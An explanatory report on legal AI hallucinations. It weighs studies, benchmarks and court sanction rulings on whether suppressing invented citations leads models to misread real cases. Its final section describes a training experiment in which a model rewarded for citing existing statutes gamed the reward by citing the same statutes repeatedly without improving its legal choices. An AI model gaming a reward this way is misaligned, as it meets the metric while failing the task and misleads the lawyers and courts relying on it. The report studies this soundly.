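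In his reply for Thomson Reuters, Dahn suggested that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He said the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions, where two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions may not be typical. They made the set difficult on purpose, because they wanted to test the claim that RAG had solved the problem and because lawyers most need research on hard questions. Their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use, which only the vendors have the data to measure.

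Dahn did not say which types of question he meant. The most likely are those with false premises and those about basic facts, such as who wrote an opinion. Leaving out both types raises the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%, so they don't explain its poor result. Its accuracy may still be 90% on easier questions, but his reply doesn't include the questions or the grades.

Pfeifer said that the study took a "wider position" on what counts as a hallucination and that LexisNexis's own analysis had found a much lower rate. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, preferred the term "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrication. The dispute is partly about terminology, but an answer that reverses a Supreme Court holding is wrong under either term.

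A more serious problem is that the scoring rule counts an answer as wrong if it contains one false statement, so longer answers are more likely to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI made errors independently and at a constant rate per word, its 21% error rate among the answers it completed would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so length would explain a little under half of the gap.

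The two sides also disagree about how much harm such errors do. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the researchers' own summary, argues that citing a real source that doesn't support the claim may be worse than inventing a case, because the real source looks authoritative. Dahn thinks lawyers can usually spot an inaccurate answer quickly by following its references and using KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. Neither measured how often lawyers catch these errors. The *Arturo D.* answer shows that a citator can miss such an error, although a lawyer who followed the reference and read *Lopez* would have found it.

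The rates are for products that the vendors have since replaced. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the tests. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the study to Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or to the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released in August 2025. However, in *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit still found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

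### Did the errors move?

If every fabrication had turned into another error, the retrieval tools should have failed about as often as GPT-4. Lexis+ AI failed far less often, which is evidence against complete relocation. Some fabrications could still have turned into misreadings, since total errors can fall while misreadings rise, as in the invented example.

The number of misreadings would settle the matter, but it cannot be determined from the study, nor can the number of fabrications that retrieval prevented. The coders' instructions include a label for correct answers that cite a nonexistent source, but Magesh and colleagues report no totals for it. For incorrect answers, the coders did not record whether the sources existed. They scored GPT-4 by the same rules as the tools, so the scoring does not bias the comparison, but it obscures the type of error that matters here.

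GPT-4 is also an imperfect stand-in for the same tools without retrieval. Westlaw's tool appears to run on a version of GPT-4, but Thomson Reuters has published little about how it works. GPT-4 was also told not to hedge, which probably led it to guess more often, while the commercial tools could decline to answer. The differences between question types are therefore more informative than the totals.

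| Hallucinated answers | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 34 | 16 | 27 | 11 |
| Specific place or date (70) | 34 | 13 | 29 | 18 |
| False premise (22) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Factual recall (30) | 17 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| All questions (202) | 87 | 34 | 66 | 34 |

More than half of the advantage Westlaw's tool had over GPT-4 comes from the factual questions, where it had 12 fewer hallucinations. But it answered only two of those 30 questions accurately, compared with nine for GPT-4, and gave incomplete answers to 23. It avoided errors there mostly by failing to answer, which makes a research tool less useful but does not mislead anyone.

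Westlaw's tool did much worse than GPT-4 on some questions. It hallucinated on 9 of the 20 questions about well-known legal rules, while GPT-4 hallucinated on one. On 30 questions drawn from Supreme Court cases, Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 14 and GPT-4 on 7. Relocation alone can't explain the difference, because even if all eight of GPT-4's errors were fabrications and each was replaced with a misreading, 15 of the Westlaw tool's 23 errors would remain unexplained. Longer answers may account for some of these extra errors, and so may irrelevant documents, which Magesh and colleagues note can interfere with a model's use of what it learned in training. Retrieval need not increase errors, since Lexis+ AI made none on the well-known rules and seven on the Supreme Court questions. Both sets of questions are too small for precise comparisons.

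Questions with a false premise offer a better test, because most of them ask for an authority that does not exist. On these questions, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool hallucinated more often than GPT-4, but only by two or three answers out of 22, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 handled 20 of the 22 correctly without retrieval, so there were few fabrications for retrieval to replace.

When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI credited him with *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision from Virginia by a different judge, Leonie Brinkema. Magesh and colleagues think the search matched the question to the case because its plaintiff was called William Luther and the short order uses the word "judge" nine times. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both Wilgarten questions in the set, while GPT-4 answered both accurately.

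The study's strongest hint of relocation involves real cases that had been overruled. Westlaw's tool was asked about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for a remedy such as an injunction also decide related claims for damages. It stated the rule with a proper citation, then added an exception with no citation. The exception's wording appeared in a Missouri decision among the search results below the answer, but the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on this point.

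Magesh and colleagues saw "numerous instances" of Westlaw's tool relying on overruled cases without citing them, although they give no count. They suspect that the tool writes the answer first and adds citations afterwards, leaving out any case that KeyCite marks with a red flag as no longer good law. If so, the filter removed the citation but left the overruled law in the answer. The Missouri case was still in the list of search results, but without a citation a lawyer had no easy way to tell that the exception came from it.

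## Do accurate citations and sound legal analysis improve together?

Stronger citations do not always come with more accurate answers. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test of AI products on 200 questions about American law, three legal research products cited stronger authority than ChatGPT but answered no more accurately. Among older models, though, those that were better at citing cases were also better at describing what the cases had decided, probably because a more capable model is better at both. If citations can improve without the analysis, a developer may fix the first and leave the second unchanged.

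### What older models knew about real cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four language models from 2023 about real federal cases, without giving them a database to search. They ran more than 800,000 queries about 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. On questions whose answers the researchers could look up, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

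Holdings are harder to mark because legal databases don't list them in a form that a program can compare. For 100 cases from each level of court, Dahl and colleagues therefore asked each model for the holding twice, with some randomness in its answers. GPT-4 then judged whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be right, so the share of contradictory pairs is a minimum error rate, which leaves out mistakes that a model repeats. To test whether a model could tell if two cases agree, they compared its answers with the labels that Shepard's attaches to later decisions.

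| Wrong answers about Supreme Court cases | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this case exist? | 20% | 0.4% | 5% | 30% |
| What is its citation? | 62% | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| What did it hold? (minimum) | 60% | 73% | 78% | 92% |
| Do these two cases agree? | 46% | 50% | 47% | 50% |

The top row is a poor measure of citation accuracy because every case in that test was real. A model that always answered "yes" would have made no errors, and GPT-3.5 almost always answered "yes". When Dahl and colleagues asked about fake cases in a separate test, the models tended to answer "yes" to those too.

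Supplying the citation for a named case is closer to what a brief requires. The four models ranked in the same order on that task as on holdings, with GPT-4 best and Llama 2 worst. They also made fewer errors about the most prominent Supreme Court cases. Both results are consistent with the idea that models fabricate and misread for the same reason, which is that they have not learned enough about obscure cases.

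GPT-4 was far better than Llama 2 at recalling citations and holdings, but the bottom row shows that it was barely better than chance at telling whether two cases agree. That task is the closest to legal analysis because it requires comparing two decisions. However, Dahl and colleagues describe their study as a test of legal knowledge, not legal reasoning.

Recall of citations and recall of holdings also match less closely across courts. GPT-4 gave a wrong citation for 62% of Supreme Court cases and 61% of district court cases, but it gave contradictory answers about the holding in 60% of the Supreme Court cases and 77% of the district court cases. GPT-3.5 showed no such gap between the courts.

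Some of the low error rates probably come from models refusing to answer, which Dahl and colleagues counted as no error. When asked for a quotation from a court of appeals decision, GPT-4 gave a false one 0.1% of the time with a plain prompt and 63.7% of the time when the prompt included three worked examples. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 0% to 100%. Refusals were rare in the study as a whole, but they are the most likely explanation for these figures. The examples probably led the models to make up quotations instead of declining to answer.

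Llama 2's tendency to deny that real cases and judges exist improved its score on one test and ruined its score on another. When asked about dissents that judges had never written, GPT-4 accepted the false premise in 69% of Supreme Court cases and Llama 2 in none. However, Llama 2 often rejected the premise by claiming that the case or the judge did not exist, although both were real. With worked examples in the prompt, it denied the existence of every real case in the main test.

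Dahl and colleagues expect such trade-offs because being faithful to the text in a prompt sometimes conflicts with being faithful to the law. If a user's question contains a legal mistake, a model that accepts the question as written will misstate the law. Similarly, if a search tool adds an overruled opinion to the prompt, a model that summarizes it faithfully will present law that is no longer valid.

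### A trial with law students

Lawyers seldom file a model's answer unedited, so the quality of the finished work they produce with these tools also matters. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an early randomized trial in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of two newer kinds of tool.

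One was Vincent AI, a RAG tool from the legal publisher vLex that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other was o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem before answering but was not connected to a legal database. Students did some assignments with each tool and some with no AI. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports 127 participants, from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version of the study in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*

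The six assignments resembled the work of a junior lawyer:

- an email to a client
- a legal memo for a partner
- a nondisclosure agreement
- a motion to consolidate
- a letter about whether a covenant not to compete was enforceable
- a written analysis of a complaint

Each student did two assignments with no AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview. The researchers rotated these conditions among three groups, so about a third of the students did each assignment under each condition. Graders who did not know which tool a student had used gave marks from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. Overall quality was the average of the five marks.

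The AI tool with more hallucinations produced better legal analysis. According to Law360's account of the March 2025 preprint, the researchers found three hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, four in work done without AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. Both tools improved overall quality in four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Students using o1-preview also wrote better legal analysis in three assignments.

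Vincent AI's gains were mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism, which make up three of the five marks. It did not improve accuracy much in any assignment and lowered it in one. With six assignments, a single decline could be chance, but the results show that work can contain few hallucinations without being more accurate. The only clear gain in accuracy came when students used o1-preview to analyze a complaint the researchers had given them. A model may be more accurate when it has the relevant document and does not need to find any law.

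The hallucination counts are small. If a hallucination were equally likely with either tool, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still occur about 6% of the time. The difference between three and four is too small to be meaningful. The counts may also include more than invented sources, since Law360 describes them as made-up facts. People working without AI produced four, so at least some of the hallucinations probably came from human error.

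Hallucinations were rare, which helps explain how the same tool could produce both the best analysis and the most hallucinations. With 127 students, each condition produced about 254 pieces of work, so at most 4% of the o1-preview assignments contained a hallucination. Even if each hallucination had lowered a grade by three marks out of seven, the average would have fallen by only 0.13. Average grades therefore barely reflect such errors, even though a judge may fine a lawyer for one.

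In a questionnaire afterwards, the students rated o1-preview as more helpful for speed and Vincent AI as more helpful for quality, but the graders saw larger gains in quality with o1-preview. Perhaps the students took Vincent AI's links to legal sources as a sign of good work. If lawyers do the same, better citations could make them less likely to check the analysis.

*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* by Barry and colleagues (2024) is the trial's entry in a public registry. It dates from December 2024, more than a month after the students had finished, so it offers less protection than usual against choosing the outcomes to fit the results. However, the vendors had little influence over the trial. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but gave the researchers no money.

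### Legal products against ChatGPT

Vals AI, which tests AI systems, scored the accuracy of answers separately from their sources. Six large law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, helped write the 200 questions and supplied model answers with the authorities they expected. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions and could use any tools except generative AI. Vals AI later excluded one question from the results because the question named the wrong jurisdiction.

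At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. An answer could earn up to three points each for accuracy and sources.

The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, ranging from 78% to 81%, and ChatGPT also scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi. On sources, the legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT. That difference adds 2.4 points to their overall score and, since accuracy was level, probably accounts for most of their lead over ChatGPT.

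The accuracy scores are averages of partial marks, and an answer with a minor error or omission gets two points out of three. A score of 80% could therefore mean that 40% of answers were fully correct and 60% had a minor error or omission. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* interprets the scores to mean that roughly one response in five contains errors, but they don't show how many answers were fully correct.

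The results by question type show more clearly than the averages that more accurate answers don't always come with better sources. ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products on five of the ten types, but it had better sources on only one, which required the latest information. So on at least four types, ChatGPT gave more accurate answers without having better sources.

One question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. ChatGPT correctly found two states with such laws in force, but it cited only an article and no statute. The legal products found some of the relevant laws or none. In other cases, ChatGPT said it could not find a particular judgment or law and then answered from what it had learned in training. These answers often earned some points.

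On another question, the AI products went wrong before they had looked for legal authority. The question was whether California law gives a right to cancel a deal or claim triple damages if "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers understood that this was about selling securities and got full marks. The AI products took it to be about real estate or failed to find the right provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%. A product could accurately describe a real estate statute that exists and is in force, but that statute would not answer the question asked.

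A model can also base its analysis on outdated law. LLRX describes an example from *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s*, a study by Blair-Stanek and colleagues. On an administrative law exam, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended.

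The source score in the Vals AI study combines fabrication with other citation problems. To get full marks, an answer had to cite the authorities in the model answer, with only minor errors in form. It got two points for valid but weaker authority, such as a lower court's decision, and one if it cited some of the expected authorities along with others that did not support the answer. An invented case and a misread one could therefore lower the score by the same amount. The six-point gap may reflect fewer invented cases, fewer misread ones or stronger authorities.

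ChatGPT also had web search, so the study compares a curated legal database with the open web. It can't show how a model would do without retrieval. Vals AI suggested that the gap in sources might close as legal products and chatbots adopted more thorough search methods. All of these scores describe the products as they were in July 2025.

The choice of products is another weakness. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. A vendor is more likely to withdraw a poor result than a good one, so the published scores may overstate how well legal products perform as a group. At least one of the participants is also a Vals AI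 customer.

If scores on individual questions varied by about 30 points around the average, chance alone could also move the difference between ChatGPT and the legal products by roughly five points in either direction. The six-point lead on sources is only just outside that range, and the equal accuracy scores could be consistent with a real difference of a few points.

### What comparisons between systems leave out

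None of these studies varied only the pressure to cite real authority. Dahl and colleagues compared models of different ability, and a more capable model can be better at both citing and reading without either skill having improved the other. An invented example shows how such a comparison can mislead. Suppose three models write briefs with and without a check that the cited authorities exist.

| Errors per 100 citations | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
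|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, without the check | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Misread, without the check | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Fabricated, with the check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misread, with the check | 29 | 20 | 11 |

In this example, the check makes every model misread more cases. Without the check, larger models produce fewer fabrications and fewer misreadings, with misreadings falling from 20 to 8. A researcher who saw only the briefs written without the check might naturally infer that suppressing fabrications also reduces misreadings.

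In the student trial, students using o1-preview produced the most hallucinations and the best analysis, but this doesn't show that accurate citation comes at the expense of analysis. o1-preview and Vincent AI differed in the underlying model as well as in access to legal sources, and Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts. GPT-4o, the model behind Vincent AI, might have helped students just as little with their analysis without vLex's database. The researchers would have needed another group of students using GPT-4o alone to find out.

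Schwarcz and colleagues argue that retrieval and reasoning improve legal work in different ways, so a tool that combines them could produce gains at least as large as the sum of their separate gains. If such a tool reduced fabrications without adding misreadings, that would be evidence against relocation, but their trial did not include one.

Clio comes closer to claiming relocation. It says that lawyers who use RAG tools should worry less about invented cases and more about real ones that the tool misdescribes, overstates or misapplies. As a vendor, Clio has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem, but its statement would be true even if the number of misread cases stayed the same. Its main evidence is the student trial, whose published hallucination counts don't separate misread cases from invented ones.

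## What do court sanction cases show about real but misread authority?

Judges who sanction lawyers over bad citations usually list them and explain what is wrong with each, whereas most product tests and trials report only totals. The rulings show that lawyers file AI-written briefs that misquote and misread real cases, sometimes without citing any invented cases, but they can't show that pressure against fabrication caused those errors, because a ruling exists only where somebody caught a mistake.

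### A brief with no invented cases

The clearest example is *United States v. Farris*, an unsigned Sixth Circuit opinion of 3 April 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty, and the trial judge raised his offense level under the federal Sentencing Guidelines for his leading role in drug trafficking. Farris appealed that increase, and his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed a principal brief and a reply.

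The judges first suspected AI because the file containing the principal brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI assistant. They then found three false quotations in the briefs, two of them accompanied by a false account of what the court had decided.

| Authority | What Howe's brief stated | What the authority contains |
|---|---|---|
| Official commentary on the Guidelines | A quotation that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant | No such sentence |
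| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed an increase, because helping with a crime without making decisions is not enough | The court upheld the increase, and the quotation is not there |
| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court set an increase aside, because nothing showed that the defendant had supervised anyone | The court set it aside over a counting rule irrelevant to Farris, and the defendant admitted supervising others |

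Howe repeated both case quotations in his reply. The judges looked for similar wording in other authorities and found none, so he did not seem to have merely mixed up his sources.

An existence check would have passed all three authorities. A word-for-word comparison would have caught the quotations, but only because Howe's brief put the claims in quotation marks. Without the quotation marks, a checker would have had to read *Washington* to learn that the defendant lost on this point.

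Howe said one of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, which he then spent six hours adding to. He prepared the reply the same way. He said he had never used the program for an appeal before and had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career. He admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft.

The Sixth Circuit held that citing real authorities "does not absolve" Howe, because he had still given the court false quotations and misleading arguments. Lawyers must verify the propositions they put forward as well as the citations. The judges added that lawyers should be careful even with tools from trusted legal companies, and cited the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues.

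The court denied Howe payment for the appeal, removed him from the case, and sent the opinion to the circuit's chief judge for possible discipline and to the Kentucky Bar Association. It did not fine him. Farris now needs new briefs from a new lawyer. Howe had filed the principal brief on 21 October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*, so the appeal started again more than five months after that filing.

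These errors fit the idea that when a claim needs support, an AI tool will cite the closest real case. Howe wanted a Sixth Circuit decision that had rejected a role increase on similar facts. *Washington* and *Anthony* both deal with role increases, and in *Anthony* the court set one aside, though for an unrelated reason. But the filings in *Mata v. Avianca* contained both misread and invented cases, so CoCounsel might have misread *Washington* and *Anthony* even if nothing had stopped it from inventing others.

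It is also unknown whether CoCounsel retrieved the two decisions or named them from memory. If it retrieved them, *Farris* is further evidence that a model can retrieve a case and still misread it.

### A repair that failed

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, Judge Jerry Edwards (2026) found similar errors in a brief drafted with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Herbert Brooks said he had tripped over a security cable in a Lowe's store in Louisiana. His lawyers asked Edwards to keep the jury from hearing about the $1.26 million Brooks had won in an earlier lawsuit. They cited two real decisions for the rule that earlier settlements and verdicts are irrelevant in a later, unrelated case. Neither decision discusses earlier settlements or verdicts, and the page they cited from one is about sanctions.

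That mismatch led Edwards to check the other citations, and he listed seven false quotations attributed to six real cases. One had "policy" where the court had written "purpose", and another had "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant", but neither change affects the law. A more serious one attributed to a New York court a whole sentence comparing the plaintiff's body with a vehicle, which the opinion does not contain.

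Brooks's lawyers were partly right about the law. Edwards barred Lowe's from mentioning the amount of the earlier award, citing a Texas decision in which the judge had done much the same. So at least some real authority supported the lawyers' position, but their brief relied on two cases that didn't support it.

*Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the sanctions order of 18 May. W. Paul Wilkins, one of the lawyers, had asked a law clerk to review Claude's draft, and the clerk found invented quotations. Wilkins asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Judge Edwards fined him $1,000 and, according to the Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal work.

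This is the closest these rulings come to a before-and-after comparison. The Straits Times describes the quotations the clerk caught as different from those in the filed brief, so Claude may have replaced one set of false quotations with another. The clerk may also have missed some that were there all along. Without the first draft, nobody can tell how many errors Claude corrected, kept or added. Wilkins was also pressing Claude to fix false quotations, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when a developer suppresses invented cases.

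### Invented cases that led to misread ones

In two other disputes, doubts about whether a case existed led to the discovery of many errors in citations to real cases. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* summarizes the December 2025 Illinois ruling in one of them, *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. Opposing counsel could not find a key case cited in the defendant's post-trial filing. A partner at the defendant's law firm then admitted she had used ChatGPT. The lead lawyer argued that this was only one bad citation in a brief that cited 58 cases.

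Opposing counsel listed fourteen places where the cited cases did not support the stated propositions. The judge agreed that these were invented quotations and holdings, not subtle differences of interpretation, and ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and one lawyer to pay $10,000. In setting the sanctions, the judge gave most weight to the lawyers' failure to disclose the full extent of the errors.

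An existence check on that brief might have found one error among 58 cases. If the other fourteen errors each involved a different case in it, about a quarter of its authorities did not support the argument. Many lawyers had worked on the brief, but the firm traced the use of AI to only one of them, so some of the fourteen could have been human mistakes.

The other dispute arose from a city fireworks show in Tennessee. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), Judge John K. Bush of the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, for their briefs in three related appeals. A footnote in the city's brief had questioned their citations, and Bush and his colleagues then checked every citation and listed the errors in an appendix.

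A count made for this reference finds 27 entries in that appendix:

- 17 misquote or misread real authority.
- 7 misstate documents in the case, such as the city's brief.
- 3 cite authority that the judges could not find as cited.

The last group has three entries, and only one is a case that they could not trace at all. Of the others, one is a section of Tennessee law, and one shares its name with a real decision that supports one of the two points at issue. The errors are less varied than the total of 17 entries suggests, since six entries involve the same false quotation from a case about lawyers' fees. In another entry, the lawyers cited *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision, for the rule that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements of fact. The leading opinion in *Alvarez* rejects such a general rule.

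Bush uses "fake citation" for misquoted and misread cases as well as invented ones, so a reader who saw only that label could easily assume the briefs were full of nonexistent cases. Irion and Egli refused to say whether they had used AI, and Bush did not find that they had. He ordered each to pay $15,000, plus the city's legal fees and double its other costs, partly because smaller fines had not stopped other lawyers.

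In a footnote, Bush remarks that AI is more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority clearly supports what the user wants. He took this from a California decision, which had taken it from a bankruptcy ruling, and he offers no data for it. If true, it would make relocation more likely.

*Whiting* itself illustrates the remark poorly. Bush thought some legitimate case law might have supported the appeal, and one false quotation in the briefs states a rule that the cited case does support. These points and Brooks's partly successful motion suggest that AI also produces bad citations where a better search could have found sound ones.

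### How many rulings involve only real authority?

Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, reports that Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. It had contained 912 in about late January. According to the UNC Law Library, roughly 60% of the filers were representing themselves and 40% were lawyers.

Charlotin codes the errors in each decision as fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented or out of date. The table's counts, made for this reference, cover 50 rulings from January 2026 and 50 from late May. Misused authority means a real case or law that the filer misquoted, misrepresented or cited when it was out of date.

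| Errors coded | 9–23 January | 19–29 May |
|---|---|---|
| Invented material only | 27 | 12 |
| Invented material and misused authority | 20 | 30 |
| Misused authority only | 3 | 6 |
| None coded | 0 | 2 |

Rulings that involve only real authority made up 6% of the coded rulings in January and 12.5% in May. Chance could easily explain that difference. Both samples come from 2026, so they can't show how the share has changed from year to year. There were such rulings earlier, since Charlotin codes an Israeli ruling from May 2025 and a German one from November 2025 this way.

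The share of rulings with any misused authority rose from 46% to 75%, which is much less likely to be chance. Since 94% of the January rulings and 88% of the May rulings involve something invented, the main change is that more rulings record misused authority alongside invented material. AI tools may now be misreading more cases, but the rise could also come from judges checking more of the remaining citations once they find an invented one, or from Charlotin coding more types of error per ruling than before.

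The number of errors within each ruling is less reliable. In *Williamson v. Meyers*, the judge identified "at least one" nonexistent authority, and Charlotin codes one. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's automated checker found at least two and several misrepresentations, but Charlotin codes the case as a single fabrication. A count of misrepresentations based on these codes would miss those in *Mendez*.

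### What the rulings leave out

Invented cases are easier to catch than misread real ones, so the number of errors caught can fall while harm increases. In outcome (c) of the hypothetical example, the model replaces fabrications with real cases and misreads most of them. The court would catch 10 errors instead of 23, but the number it missed would more than double.

Even after a judge has caught them, misread cases are also less likely than invented ones to enter Charlotin's database. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated hallucinations. An invented case immediately suggests AI, whereas a misread one can look like ordinary carelessness. In *Farris*, the name of the file gave the judges an unusually clear sign that AI had been used.

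Opponents who search for errors may find more of them, but they also have an interest in exaggerating. Mealey's (2026) reports in *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing 'Systemic Issues'* that after Edwards questioned Brooks's lawyers, Lowe's claimed to have found a habit of misquoting and misstating the law throughout their firm. Wilkins asked the court to ignore this claim. If Lowe's was right, many of the firm's errors had gone unpunished in other cases.

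Judges sometimes deliberately exclude misread cases when they count fabricated citations. In April 2026, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein fined Tricia Lindsay $2,500 in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* for inventing citations in two briefs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces his definition of "fabricated". He counted a citation only if he could not find the case by name, or if the case was not where Lindsay said it was and had nothing to do with her point. He excluded real cases on the right topic even if Lindsay had completely mischaracterized their holdings, although he called such citations "grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions".

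If Lindsay had used a tool that replaced each invented case with a real but misread case on the same topic, Gorenstein's count would have been zero. His definition would also exclude the misread holding of *Washington* in *Farris*. Bush's label, by contrast, groups misread cases with invented ones. A researcher who compared the two judges' totals could therefore mistake a difference in definition for a difference in the briefs.

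Such definitions could also affect what lawyers check. A lawyer who expects a fine only for invented cases has reason to look up each case name and stop there. But judges also punish other errors severely. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, a May 2026 Alabama ruling, Charlotin codes four quotations as false and nothing as invented. The judge removed the lawyer from the case, barred the lawyer from the court for six months and referred the matter to the state bar.

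Sanctions may not have suppressed fabrication. Two months after Gorenstein first ordered Lindsay to explain her citations, she filed a brief in another court with two more fabricated ones. The Straits Times reports that, in Charlotin's data, hallucinations in court filings increased eightfold in a year. If pressure from courts has not reduced fabrication, it can't have turned many fabrications into other errors.

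That eightfold increase does not mean that AI became less reliable, because nobody knows how many filings used it. If the number of AI-assisted filings had grown tenfold over the same period, the rate of caught hallucinations per filing would have fallen by 20%. Judges may also have become better at recognizing hallucinations, and the crowd-sourced database may have received more reports as it became better known.

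The database also can't show whether legal research tools misread more cases than chatbots do. Most filers whose tool is known used general chatbots, especially ChatGPT, but Charlotin names a tool in only 6 of the 50 May rulings. The Straits Times reports that the data suggest specialized legal tools are more reliable, but those tools would also appear less often if fewer people used them or if the lawyers using them checked their work more carefully.

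Even when Charlotin names a legal tool, that tool may not have caused the errors. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, and their filings contained two fabricated cases and four false quotations. The court imposed $31,100 in sanctions. Charlotin does not code which tool produced which error, so the case can't show whether retrieval from a legal database changes the mix of errors.

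Gorenstein rejected Lindsay's suggestion that her fake citations came from an established legal research service, because there was no evidence that any such service produces them. But three months earlier, according to Charlotin, the judge in *Gharavi v. Google* had traced a nonexistent case citation to Bloomberg Law and declined to impose sanctions. Legal databases therefore can't be assumed to eliminate fabrication, and any test of whether suppressing it relocates errors would have to check this first.

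### How often did lawyers misdescribe cases before AI?

Lawyers misquoted and misread cases long before they had chatbots. Edwards cites *Precision Specialty Metals v. United States*, a 2003 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld a sanction against a lawyer for misquoting two judicial opinions and leaving out parts of them. Bush relies on another appeals court's 1991 description of appeals that are "frivolous as argued", a category that covers lawyers who mischaracterize clear authority against them. These cases do not show how often such errors occur.

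That rate matters because replacing a lawyer's work with AI may leave the number of misread cases unchanged. Suppose 10% of the cases cited in AI-assisted briefs are misread. That is no worse than the work of lawyers without AI if they also misread 10%, but if they misread only 2%, the tool has introduced many new errors. Neither result would show that suppressing fabricated citations relocates errors, because the tool might have misread the same cases without that suppression.

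We can't estimate that rate from the few hallucinations that Schwarcz and colleagues found in students' work done without AI, because students doing set assignments are not a good substitute for practicing lawyers.

A better baseline would come from briefs that lawyers filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers could draw a random sample, which would include briefs that no judge ever questioned, and match it by court and case type with briefs from 2026. Lawyers who did not know each brief's date could then read the cited opinions and count the false quotations and misread holdings. The researchers would also need to record which recent briefs involved AI and whether the tool searched a legal database. Without those records, they could not tell whether AI use explained any difference between the two periods.

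## What happens when a model is rewarded for citing law that exists?

Training experiments are better evidence than court rulings of how pressure against fabrication affects other errors, because researchers choose what to reward, while nobody can rerun the same brief without that pressure. In the most direct experiment so far, Hu and colleagues rewarded a model for citing real Chinese statutes, and it learned to cite the same real statutes over and over. False citations per answer probably fell by a little under half, but the model barely improved at choosing the statutes a court would apply.

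Hu and colleagues did not check whether the model described those statutes correctly, so the experiment does not establish whether errors moved from false citations to misread law, although their figures narrow the possibilities.

### The reward and the three models

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 2.7 million worked examples drawn from Chinese court documents. They then used reinforcement learning to make two more versions. Both used the same training data and combined an existence reward with the same primary rewards, which score the final answers to legal tasks. One version, trained with ordinary GRPO, kept the existence reward throughout. The other followed an automatic schedule that switched the existence reward off once it stopped helping. The researchers tested all three models on the same selection of cases from ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 real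 criminal, civil and administrative cases.

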